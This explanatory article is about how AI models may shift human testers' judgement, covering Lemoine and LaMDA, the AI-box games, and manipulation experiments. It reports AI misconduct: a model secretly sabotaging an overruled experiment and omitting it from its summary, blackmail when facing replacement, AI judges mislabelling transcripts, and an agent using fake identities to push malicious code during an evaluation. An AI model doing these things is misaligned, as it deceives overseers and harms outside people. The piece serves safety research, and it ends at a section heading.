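# Protecting human evaluators from manipulation during long interactive model testing

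## What long interactive testing is and why testers need protection

In interactive testing, a person evaluates an AI model by conversing with it over many turns and adapting to its replies. The usual alternative is a benchmark, in which a program asks the model a fixed set of questions and scores its answers. Testers (employees, contractors, outside evaluators, volunteers) may spend hours in one conversation or return to the same model for weeks. The model may shift their judgement of it, and the work may harm their mental health. The best-known tester whose judgement shifted is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who in 2022 became convinced that the chatbot he was testing was sentient.

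### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was Google's unreleased system for building chatbots. Lemoine worked in the company's Responsible AI organisation and signed up in autumn 2021 to test whether LaMDA used discriminatory or hateful speech, Nitasha Tiku reported in the Washington Post (*The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, 2022). Lemoine told Futurism in 2023 that the safety team had a long list of concerns and could find nobody to take on bias, so it borrowed him for a quarter. He put LaMDA through various activities and conversations, noted anything that looked problematic, and gave his notes to the developers so they could retrain the model.

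Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022) reported that Lemoine asked LaMDA some questions about religion, partly because he was testing for prejudice against particular faiths. He noticed LaMDA producing text about its own rights and personhood in those exchanges, and he pressed further. In one conversation they discussed Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, under which a robot protects its own existence unless a human orders otherwise or a human would come to harm. Lemoine objected that the law seemed to describe mechanical slaves. LaMDA responded with a question about how a slave differs from a butler. Lemoine answered that a butler gets paid, and the model's next output was that it didn't need money because it was an AI. He told Tiku that this apparent awareness of its own needs "led me down the rabbit hole".

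In April 2022 Lemoine sent senior executives a document titled "Is LaMDA Sentient?", which included excerpts of the model describing a deep fear of being turned off. A Google vice president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, and the head of Responsible Innovation, Jen Gennai, looked into the claim and dismissed it. Lemoine then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. On 6 June Google put him on paid leave for breaching its confidentiality policy. Before losing access to his account, he wrote to an internal mailing list of 200 people under the subject line "LaMDA is sentient", but nobody replied. Tiku's article appeared on 11 June, and Google fired him on 22 July.

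Google gave Lemoine's conduct as the reason for his dismissal, telling CNN (2022) that he had persistently violated "employment and data security policies", including the duty to safeguard product information. It also called his claims that LaMDA was sentient "wholly unfounded". In a longer statement quoted in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*, the company added that LaMDA had been through 11 reviews and that it had spent many months trying to clarify the matter with him. Lemoine still believed LaMDA was sentient when Futurism spoke to him the following year.

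The tester's view changed during testing, but the case does not show that LaMDA intended to change it. A simpler explanation is that a system built to continue a dialogue tends to follow the direction the user sets. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it said no and called itself "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine told her that she had never treated it like a person, so it had given her the robot she wanted. She tried again, following his advice on phrasing, and the conversation flowed. If LaMDA's account of itself depended on how people addressed it, then its talk of fear was weak evidence of fear, and equally weak evidence of a plan to win Lemoine over. Lemoine's explanation also made the hypothesis that LaMDA was a person impossible to disprove, since he could attribute any denial to the model's wish to please.

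His method did not help. By his own account, he concluded as a priest that LaMDA was a person, and only then tried to devise experiments to prove it. The transcript he published, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), joins several sessions into one. He and a collaborator edited their own prompts for readability, though never the model's responses, and one of their questions presupposes that LaMDA would like more people to know it is sentient. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team who had not been in the conversation, read a shortened version and saw a computer program.

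It is hard to say how much of this the conversations themselves caused. Tiku suggested that Lemoine, an ordained mystic Christian priest who had studied the occult, may have been predestined to believe in LaMDA. Nobody recorded what he thought about machine minds before he started. This is also a single case, known mostly through journalism and his own testimony.

A tester is independent when their verdict follows from the evidence and not from the model's framing or their attachment to the model. Manipulation means changing someone's beliefs or actions by deceiving them, exploiting their emotions or biases, or altering their incentives, rather than by giving them good reasons. A tester can therefore change their mind and remain independent. If LaMDA's replies about butlers contained a good argument against Lemoine's reading of Asimov, he was right to be persuaded by it, but he was not entitled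 to conclude from a good reply that LaMDA was a person. A model can also compromise a tester's independence without scheming, for instance through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user.

### Who does the testing, and why it takes so long

Much interactive testing is red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model produce harmful or unintended behaviour. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military, which assigned some of its own forces to play the enemy in Cold War exercises. Computer security specialists later adopted the term, followed by AI developers. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six public exercises and surveyed the research literature, and found no consensus on what red-teaming covers, how to organise it or how to judge whether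 it worked. Lemoine's bias assignment would probably count. Other interactive testing would not, such as spending a month checking whether a model's personality stays stable without trying to make it fail.

Testers have little in common. Large developers keep in-house teams. Their members have secure jobs, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that they may be unable to refuse a request, and their non-disclosure agreements may stop them from raising concerns in public. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. In its early work, Anthropic told several hundred untrained crowdworkers to make its chatbot behave badly. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked the largest models, including some novices and a few children. Companies also pass the work to outside vendors, often overseas, where labour protections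 are harder to assert. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and independent evaluators, such as METR, also run tests.

Their live exposure (time spent talking with the model rather than reading transcripts) varies just as much. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, organisers put time limits on crowdworkers and conference volunteers, either per person or per task. Handpicked experts had fewer time restrictions, and some could use versions without safety guardrails. The experts, whose verdicts a lab has most reason to trust, therefore tend to get the longest and least filtered exposure.

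Long interactive testing can find failures that benchmarks miss, although benchmarks are cheap, repeatable and unaffected by a tester's mood. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports that many defences that look robust under fixed tests degrade sharply once an attacker adapts or spreads the attack over several turns, and that even well-aligned models can drift into unsafe actions under prolonged prompting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that automated tools generate attacks in bulk, human specialists then look for the multi-step and context-dependent attacks that the tools overlook, and engineers turn whatever the specialists find into automated tests for every later release.

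One model can attack another for a thousand turns, so length alone is not a reason to use a human tester. Human testers are useful because they can notice something nobody thought to list and pursue it. Lemoine did this when the conversation turned to personhood, and the same habit also leads testers away from the protocol.

Cutting sessions short can leave some risks untested. Feffer and colleagues found that some crowdworkers with limited time kept probing the same risk area because harmful outputs came easily there, so they may have missed risks that take more work to bring out. This is why some test conversations last several hours. Testing also continues over weeks because some failures need more than one session to appear. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* lists attacks that corrupt an agent's long-term memory, and others that plant instructions which take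 effect only in a later session. A system that passes today may also fail after an upgrade, and for this reason *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats red-teaming as continuous work, which requires testers to return repeatedly. Testing whether a model cultivates attachment in its users over a month requires a person, or a convincing substitute for one, to interact with it for a month.

### Judgement and wellbeing

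In a long interactive test, the result depends on the tester's judgment. If the model influences that judgment, the result can be wrong without any sign of it in the written report. This harms those who rely on the result, first the team that decides on release and eventually the public. The work can also harm the tester's own wellbeing. The nearest precedent for this is content moderation, the work of removing abusive material from social media. Gillespie and colleagues observe that testers and moderators handle strikingly similar categories of material, from graphic violence and child abuse to self-harm, and that both companies and critics were slow to notice how the work affected moderators.

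Long interactive testing can harm the tester without harming the test results, and the reverse. A tester can be badly shaken by a week of violent role-play and still file an accurate report, while another can enjoy every session, grow fond of the model and file a worthless one. A survey of staff wellbeing would identify only the first tester.

Distress and impaired judgement can each lead to the other. Exhausted or upset testers are likely to check less and accept the model's account more readily, especially if a friendly model has become the most pleasant company in their working day. Testers who come to believe that the model can suffer must still provoke it and hand over notes for its retraining. This could easily cause moral injury, meaning lasting guilt or shame from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing acts that violate one's moral beliefs. Lemoine's last message to his colleagues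 described LaMDA as "a sweet kid" and asked them to take good care of it in his absence. Confidentiality makes both problems worse, because testers often may not tell the friends and relatives who might say "it's a program". These effects are plausible but mostly inferred. Lemoine's case is an example of a tester losing his judgement and then his job, but it doesn't show whether distress weakened his judgement.

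### From the AI box to superpersuasion

People worried that talking to an AI might be dangerous before any chatbot was capable enough to justify the worry. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, was arguing with people who proposed to keep an advanced AI in sealed hardware, where it could only converse with people. He held that a sufficiently intelligent system would talk its keepers into releasing it. They replied that they could not imagine any words that would persuade them, so he offered to play the AI.

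The game ran over a private text channel for at least two hours. Yudkowsky played the boxed AI, and the sceptic played a gatekeeper with sole power to release it. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would owe him money, $10 for Nathan Russell in the March game and $20 for David McFadzean in July. They agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the minimum time. After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules. The AI player may lie, and may use any form of persuasion inside the fiction, but may not offer anything of real value outside it. The release has to be voluntary, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words does not count. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including plain stubbornness, but must keep talking until the time is up. Neither side may reveal afterwards how the conversation went.

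Both gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for stakes of up to thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and stopped.

Yudkowsky's three wins in five games prove little, and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He kept the transcripts secret because he thought a reader who saw the winning argument would say "I wouldn't have been convinced by that" and learn nothing. That reason has some merit, but without transcripts nobody can tell whether the gatekeepers gave way to emotional pressure, to a sound argument within the story, or to the thought that losing would usefully advertise the danger of AI. Nor can anyone check that the players kept to the rules or try the same approach on someone else. Some later players did publish their logs, but mostly from games the gatekeeper won, so the published logs overrepresent gatekeeper wins. The gatekeeper's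 motive also seems to matter. The gatekeeper who lost the first of the high-stakes games said afterwards that he had been indifferent to the money and curious about the method, and he doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win.

The rules also put the gatekeeper at disadvantages that a laboratory need not copy. A single gatekeeper decides without consulting friends, may not leave, and cannot check any claim independently because the AI player supplies the results of every test. Yudkowsky saw this and suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers. A tester with colleagues, breaks and no power to release anything is in a far better position than Russell or McFadzean was. The games also hurt the players, which deserves more attention than it usually gets. Yudkowsky disliked the person he turned into when he began to lose. In a later series between other players,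 a gatekeeper who had won still described the session, a two-hour text game with another human volunteer, as emotionally wrecking and did not want to play again soon.

By the mid-2020s, when capable chatbots were in daily use, the same community had begun to give advice based on this worry. One appeal asked readers, especially safety researchers, to talk less with AI models directly, on the grounds that influence grows with time spent. The author's grandparents had publicly resolved not to buy a timeshare, then bought one after a few hours alone with the salesman. Critics answered that a model which mirrors its user's mood could produce the known cases of chatbot-related delusion without targeting anyone, and that a model which forgets each conversation could hardly carry out a campaign of manipulation. The second objection is weaker for products that remember their users.

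A more detailed set of proposals against "superpersuasion", meaning persuasive ability beyond the human range, borrowed its form from computer security. Its central idea is a small designated staff who alone talk to newly trained models and have no other access to the company's systems. Caps on time and work in pairs are among the supporting measures. The plan rests on three assumptions:

- Persuasion is gradual. No single message can capture a reader, so it makes sense to ration exposure.
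- Persuasion is hard to detect, for colleagues as well as for software. The author put only 45% on this, and noted that many more protections become available if it is false.
- Persuasion does not spread. A model may convince one person, but that person does not acquire the model's power to convince the next.

Lemoine's story fits the assumption of gradual change, since his belief developed over months. It mostly fits the assumption about spread, because although he had one collaborator, his message to 200 colleagues drew no reply and his transcript did not persuade Mitchell. It does not fit the assumption about detection, because he announced his change of mind himself, first to senior executives and then to the mailing list. But cases like his are the ones that become public. If a tester became slightly too generous towards a model and said nothing, newspapers would have nothing to report.

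Work on the two risks has developed largely separately. Guidance on red-teamers' wellbeing comes from content moderation, where the hazard is the material on the screen, and it rarely covers the possibility that the model is influencing the tester. Writing on manipulation rarely covers working conditions. For example, under the plan for a designated staff, the company would screen recruits for psychological stability and rescreen them every few months, bar them from ever transferring to another post there, and remove them within a day if they tried to get round the limits. The plan has almost nothing on what the company owes them if the work goes badly. Under these terms, a tester who began to feel attached to the model would have strong reasons not to report it.

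## How a model can shift a tester's judgement

A model could influence a tester by changing what the tester stands to gain or lose, by arguing, or by creating a false belief. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) calls these incentivisation, persuasion and deception, and uses them to classify how a misaligned AI system might manipulate staff at the company that built it. The paper uses "misaligned" to describe a system that acts on its own towards a goal contrary to that of its developers or users. It focuses on employees who use the system in their everyday work, but such a system could also gain from influencing a tester's verdict.

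### Incentives, persuasion and deception

Each of the three divides in two. The table gives an invented testing example of each.

| Route | How it works | What a tester might meet |
|---|---|---|
| Inducement | A reward makes compliance rational | The model offers to reveal a striking security flaw, good enough to publish, if the tester drops the remaining questions about deception |
| Threat | A cost makes refusal irrational | A model with access to the tester's email mentions a private message, then asks for a lenient report |
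| Persuasion by reasons | Arguments that look valid change the tester's view | The model argues that a failed answer came from an ambiguous prompt and should not count |
| Persuasion by exploiting bias | Flattery, sympathy or social pressure changes the tester's view | After three weeks of praise, the model asks whether someone so perceptive really needs a second reader |
| False statement | The tester believes something untrue | The model reports that it ran a check and found nothing, when it ran no check |
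| Selective omission | True statements leave a false impression | The model summarises a long log accurately, except for the two turns in which it helped with a forbidden request |

It is debatable whether persuading someone with reasons counts as manipulation. Dassanayake and colleagues include it because the reasons may be only superficially valid. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, exclude it, and treat influence as manipulation only when it bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Their distinction is closer to the one drawn earlier, since good reasons do not compromise a tester's independence. But a tester often cannot check the premises of an argument about how the model works, and accepting the argument then means trusting the model.

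Dassanayake and colleagues list more than thirty manipulation techniques, several of which take time to work. A model could secure small agreements before asking for larger ones, repeat an idea until it feels familiar, undermine a person's confidence so that they rely on the model more, or make itself an indispensable source of support. A tester who returns to the same model every day for a month gives it far more opportunity to use these techniques than a member of the public who asks one question.

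A model that appeals to its own suffering may argue that systems like it have moral status while vividly describing its distress to a tester who is tired and fond of it, and the description may be false. Dassanayake and colleagues discuss these appeals separately because they could turn an employee into a passionate advocate for the system who acts entirely in good faith. LaMDA's talk of fear had something like this effect on Lemoine. The paper takes no position on whether such claims could be true, and a tester cannot settle the question either. The claim also interferes directly with the test, because the obvious way to help a model hurt by hostile questions is to stop asking them. A tester can take the claim seriously as a question about the model's welfare without treating it as evidence that the model is safe.

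Dassanayake and colleagues argue for taking manipulation seriously in three steps. First, a misaligned system would probably try it, because people are often the weakest point in a security system and a model used throughout a company talks to many of them. Second, it would probably succeed, because models already persuade about as well as people in some settings, never tire, and could exploit commercial pressure and the technical complexity of the work. Third, success could be catastrophic if an employee helped the system copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server, or if a long campaign made the company less cautious.

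The second step has the weakest support. Dassanayake and colleagues cite a trial in which GPT-4, given a few demographic facts, outperformed human debaters 64% of the time, and another in which conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% for two months. In a third, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat human persuaders at steering people towards both right and wrong quiz answers, even though the quiz-takers had money at stake. The people in these trials were strangers to the model and had little to lose by changing their minds. Persuading an engineer to leak a company's most valuable asset is a very different task. Dassanayake and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested models on such a task in realistic conditions, and they thought it unlikely that the systems of 2025 could carry out an advanced attack.

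But a tester is easier to manipulate than that engineer, who would have to do something alarming, such as disabling a monitor or handing over a password, and would probably notice. The tester could distort a report just by calling a serious problem minor or dropping a line of questioning a day too early. Modest persuasive effects may have little bearing on the theft of weights, but they are more relevant to test reports.

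### Influence without intent

Three routes need no goal on the model's part: sycophancy, rapport and a good track record.

A sycophantic model tends to support the tester's hypothesis, whether or not that hypothesis favours the model. A tester who suspects a hidden goal and keeps asking about it may eventually get a confession, while a colleague who suspects that the same model is harmless may get reassurance. Both will feel that the conversation confirmed their view. Sycophancy can therefore cause false alarms as well as false reassurance, and a lab that watches only for testers who have grown lenient will miss those who have grown too suspicious.

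Training can make this worse, and for some people more than others. Dassanayake and colleagues describe work by Williams and colleagues, who optimised models for positive feedback from users. Without being instructed to, the models learned to manipulate vulnerable users with harmful encouragement while behaving appropriately with everyone else. If a model under test has learned a similar habit, one tester may see behaviour that the rest of the team never sees, and the team may attribute the unusual report to the tester rather than the model.

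Rapport with a model affects how testers ask questions as much as how they judge the answers. Testers who like a model may phrase a hostile probe more gently, accept the first refusal as typical, or read an ambiguous reply charitably. Each choice is defensible on its own, so the shift in judgement is hard to spot in a transcript.

Reliance on a source that is usually right is the most ordinary of the three routes. Suppose that 2% of a model's summaries contain an error and the tester checks one in ten. The tester will find about one error in every 500 summaries, while about nine others enter the record unnoticed. Because the tester sees so few errors, the model seems very reliable and checking less often seems sensible.

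The most detailed evidence on sycophancy and attachment in long use comes from chatbot users rather than testers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on chat histories, some collected through a support group, from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. After reading samples, the researchers drew up 28 categories of user and chatbot behaviour and had another language model label every message. Its labels matched the majority of human raters in 77.9% of 560 sampled judgements.

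Moore and colleagues report sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbot messages in their logs in one part of their paper, and more than 80% in another. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. When one user speculated that an inability to feel stillness might prevent an AI from being sentient, the chatbot called the idea "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". A tester who received the same reply might spend the next day pursuing the idea.

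Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages, and did so in 18 of the 19 logs. All 19 users expressed friendship or romantic interest and treated the chatbot as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest in return in the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience.

These figures do not show how often chatbots harm people, because Moore and colleagues selected users who had already come to harm, excluded logs without signs of delusion, and had no comparison group of people who chatted just as long and stayed well. The logs also do not show who led whom, which was unclear in Lemoine's case too. They do show that sycophancy, claims of sentience and declarations of attachment can occur together throughout very long exchanges. A tester probing for claims of sentience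 will deliberately elicit some of that pattern, and then has to remember having done so.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest of the controlled experiments discussed here. They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies, one for each pairing of a subject (public policy, finance or health) with a country (the UK, the US or India). They recruited 10,101 participants in total through crowd-working platforms.

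Participants first placed their view on a scale from 0 to 100, for instance on a government policy or on how to divide an investment between two funds. The researchers then assigned about a third of them to each of three conditions:

- **Cards.** Participants read static cards that favoured one side and never talked to the model.
- **Covert goal.** Participants talked to a model with secret instructions to win them over to one side, but without inventing facts or deceiving them.
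- **Covert goal with manipulation.** The model had the same kind of goal and explicit instructions to pursue it with manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

After a conversation of at least five exchanges, participants gave their view again and chose whether to act on it, first in principle (by signing a petition or consulting an adviser) and then with money from their bonus. The cards were also one-sided, so the studies measure what a one-sided conversation adds to one-sided reading.

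The results below are odds ratios, which are the odds of an outcome after talking to the model divided by the odds after reading the cards. A value of 1 means no difference. Each pair lists the ratio for the model told to manipulate, then the ratio for the model with only a covert goal.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view grew much stronger | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
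| View switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Agreed in principle to act | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In finance, among participants whose starting preference opposed the model's goal, 65% switched funds after talking to the manipulating model and 62% after talking to the model with only a covert goal, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. In health, the model with only a covert goal was worse than the cards at strengthening views. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics made the model dull, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. The health cards, presented as reviews from focus groups, were also unusually persuasive.

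Participants in the finance task had no firm opinions of the funds because the funds were fictitious. A tester's first impression of an unfamiliar model may be just as easy to change. A political conviction, or a settled view about whether machines can think, is probably harder to change. This is an analogy, though, and the finance result may partly reflect participants learning something useful from a conversation about risk.

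Results also differed by country. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other less often. Indian participants were more willing to commit to action on health and policy, although fewer of them had strengthened their views. These comparisons pool all three conditions, including the cards, and the researchers adapted the policies and funds to each country. The comparisons therefore show that populations respond differently to one-sided material, but not that any nationality is more vulnerable to AI. A lab with testers in several countries still has reason not to assume that a check validated on one team will work for another.

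The most useful finding for testing is that using manipulative cues more often did not reliably make a model more influential. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model search every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found them in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model with only a covert goal. Yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two models, and across all three subjects only three of twelve outcomes did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less change of belief, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on outside sources of information were associated with slightly more. No cue was significantly associated with what people did.

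A reviewer who counts manipulative phrases in a transcript measures the model's conduct but learns little about whether the tester was swayed. The count still matters, since a model that tries to frighten people has a defect whether or not it succeeds. But a transcript with hardly any such phrases offers weak reassurance, because the politer model was often just as persuasive. The phrases are also hard to count. On a set of difficult examples, the automated judge agreed with ordinary human raters only 57.3% of the time. Experts who labelled a small sample agreed slightly more with the judge than with the ordinary raters, though their agreement with both was low.

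Both versions of the chatbot had secret instructions to argue for one side, but participants didn't seem to notice how one-sided the conversations were. Asked to rate on a five-point scale whether the policy chatbot offered a balanced and objective perspective, they gave it an average of 3.7 when it had only a covert goal and 3.5 when it was also told to manipulate. The finance scores were also about 3.5. If testers resemble these participants, asking them whether the model seemed fair is unlikely to reveal much.

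### Manipulation of simulated people

In the DeepMind studies, researchers gave the model its goal. Other evaluations have tested whether models deceive or pressure people without such instructions, usually with software simulating the people.

Dassanayake and colleagues cite the best-known result, Anthropic's 2025 finding that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in those scenarios. They looked for new failures in models from six companies, using an automated auditor to simulate fictional workplaces.

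One scenario is an example of selective omission. Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent in a fictional AI safety project, where it had done two months of good work and was the unofficial technical lead. It had objected on welfare grounds to an experiment that would remove some of another model's internal representations, but the fictional project leader had overruled it. In one run, Gemini replaced the data that defined the intervention with zeros, so that the experiment ran normally but changed nothing. It then reported a successful run with no errors and left the substitution out of its summary. Gemini admitted what it had done only when the leader asked whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary had omitted any local changes.

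Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs of this scenario and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an action once in 20 runs, and the ten other models never did in 200. Many of them interfered openly, which leaves the humans able to respond. Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models, because they searched for situations that produced failures and tuned this one partly on Gemini. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. The scenario suggests an easy habit for testers who depend on a model's summaries, which is to ask specific questions about what a summary leaves out.

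A tester unsure of a transcript may well ask an AI judge for a second opinion. In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model had complied. The correct answer was always no. When told that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would serve as negative examples in training, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When told that "compliant" transcripts would be the negative examples instead, it gave the wrong label in 16.7%. In some of the recorded reasoning, a judge acknowledged the refusal and then chose the false label to protect behaviour it considered right.

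With a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's errors fell to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to give a valid label. The researchers had chosen refusals of a kind that Claude models tend to defend, and judges from other companies made far fewer errors on them. So a judge from the same family as the tested model may not give a neutral second opinion, particularly if it has information about what the verdict is for, but the result doesn't show that AI judges are generally unreliable.

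### The July 2026 incident and other real targets

Real people became targets during a test in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. Its staff had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

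In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. It also sent people messages and files to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm.

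Nobody had told the agent to deceive. In some runs, a faulty prompt led it to conclude it could not solve the task within the rules, which may have pushed it towards breaking them. But it behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed. In its follow-up, AISI (2026) treated alignment failures as one contributing cause, along with weaknesses in its own security that it had since worked to fix.

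*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulated replicas of the evaluation to examine whether the model thought the people were part of the exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Results were similar for models from other companies.

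The model's targets were outsiders, and the incident gives no reason to think that it tried to mislead AISI's staff about the results. The incident still supports the first step of the threat argument, since a model under test turned to impersonation and manufactured support because they might help it finish a task. It also shows how a model's stated reasoning can make a tester's verdict more lenient. A tester who reads "these people are simulated" in that reasoning may record the behaviour as a harmless misunderstanding. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

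Lynch and colleagues mention another real target, this time outside any test: a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After he rejected code from an autonomous agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to force him to reconsider. In both cases the pressure was public and crude, and the targets could see that someone wanted something from them, but a tester in a friendly conversation may get no such signal.

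### The arithmetic of selective evidence

Small nudges can add up even if no single reply is persuasive. Suppose a tester begins with 1% confidence in a false claim, such as that a model never conceals its mistakes. The tester treats each supportive reply as 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. But the replies are worthless as evidence, because the model produces supportive material whether or not the claim is true.

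Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. The tester starts at odds of 1 to 99 and multiplies them by 1.2 for every supportive reply. After 40 replies, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.2⁴⁰, or about 1,470. They are now 1,470 to 99, a probability of 94%.

| Supportive replies | Each counted as 1.2 to 1 | Each counted as 1.1 to 1 | Each counted as worthless |
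|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| 20 | 28% | 6% | 1% |
| 30 | 71% | 15% | 1% |
| 40 | 94% | 31% | 1% |

A tester who knows that the model flatters people, and cuts the apparent weight of each reply from 1.2 to 1.1, still ends with a belief of 31%. If the test stops after ten replies, even the trusting tester's belief reaches only 6%. It doesn't pass 50% until the 26th reply. The last column is correct.

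The tester in this example handles each reply reasonably but makes a false assumption about how the replies were chosen. An honest model might give supportive replies 60% of the time when a claim is true and 50% of the time when it is false. The ratio for a supportive reply is again 1.2, but an unsupportive reply now counts against the claim, with a ratio of 0.8. If the claim is false, 40 replies will typically split 20 and 20, and the tester's confidence will fall from 1% to about 0.4%. Selection removes the unsupportive replies that should have lowered the tester's confidence. This can mislead the tester even if every remaining statement is true and the model intends nothing, since sycophancy filters replies in the same way as deliberate omission.

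An ideal reasoner who knew about the filter would give supportive replies no weight and stay at 1%. A reasoner who did not know might still work it out, because 40 supportive replies in a row should make the tester suspicious of the source. On the same assumptions, an honest model would produce such a run less than once in 700 million attempts, even if the claim were true. But a few token objections disguise the filter. With 30 supportive replies and ten unsupportive ones, belief in the false claim still rises from 1% to about 20%. Few people would find that mix suspicious, since an honest model discussing a true claim would produce one at least as favourable about one time in 28.

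The calculation treats each reply as new evidence, which exaggerates their combined weight because replies in real conversations repeat one another. It also assumes that people update by formula, which they don't. Nobody has measured whether a typical supportive reply moves a tester by a ratio of 1.2, 1.02 or not at all. The calculation shows that a tester can end up confidently wrong without a dramatic lapse, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens.

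### Whether expertise and warnings protect testers

Most of the people in these studies were ordinary users or paid volunteers, whereas testers know how language models work and expect to be misled, which should give them some protection. The maintainer who refused the malicious code was similarly protected by relevant knowledge and a routine that required a human to review the change. Dassanayake and colleagues also write that people who know they are in a study of manipulation are harder to persuade, but their evidence is weak for a claim about conversations with AI. They cite only a paper reassessing the Hawthorne studies, the factory experiments known for the idea that people behave differently when observed.

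Expertise is also specific. A specialist in cyberattacks may know little about how rapport changes judgement, and someone who can explain sycophancy in detail may be unable to check a model's account of its own inner states. Lemoine was an engineer. The experts who helped Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation and influence professionally, but even they had trouble agreeing with others on which hard examples contained manipulation, although they were judging text at leisure and had no relationship with the model.

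A warning helps to the extent that it changes how much weight the tester gives the evidence, and judging by the arithmetic, a partial adjustment is probably not enough. But a tester who overcorrects and dismisses everything the model produces will reject good reasons along with bad ones, and may report a defect where the model was right. Warnings seem most useful when they are tied to something the tester can do, such as looking for missing replies. Whether practice at resisting manipulation works better than a warning alone is a separate question about how to prepare testers.

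Short studies of laypeople may overstate or understate the danger to professional testers. They may overstate it because DeepMind's participants did not know that the model had a hidden goal, had little at stake, and could not consult a colleague or look anything up. They may understate it because those participants talked to a model with its safety training intact, some for as few as five exchanges, and never saw it again. Professional testers may spend weeks with a version that has fewer safeguards, have their reputations tied to their findings, and gradually reveal to the model what impresses them. None of the experiments described here included such testers, so it is unknown how large the effect on them is, or even whether it is larger or smaller than the effect on the public.

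## Deciding what people must test, and choosing and preparing the testers

The simplest way to protect testers is to leave them out of tests that do not need them, since people won't grow fond of a model they never talk to. Before choosing testers, a lab can review the planned tests to identify what each one requires a person to do.

### Sorting the tests

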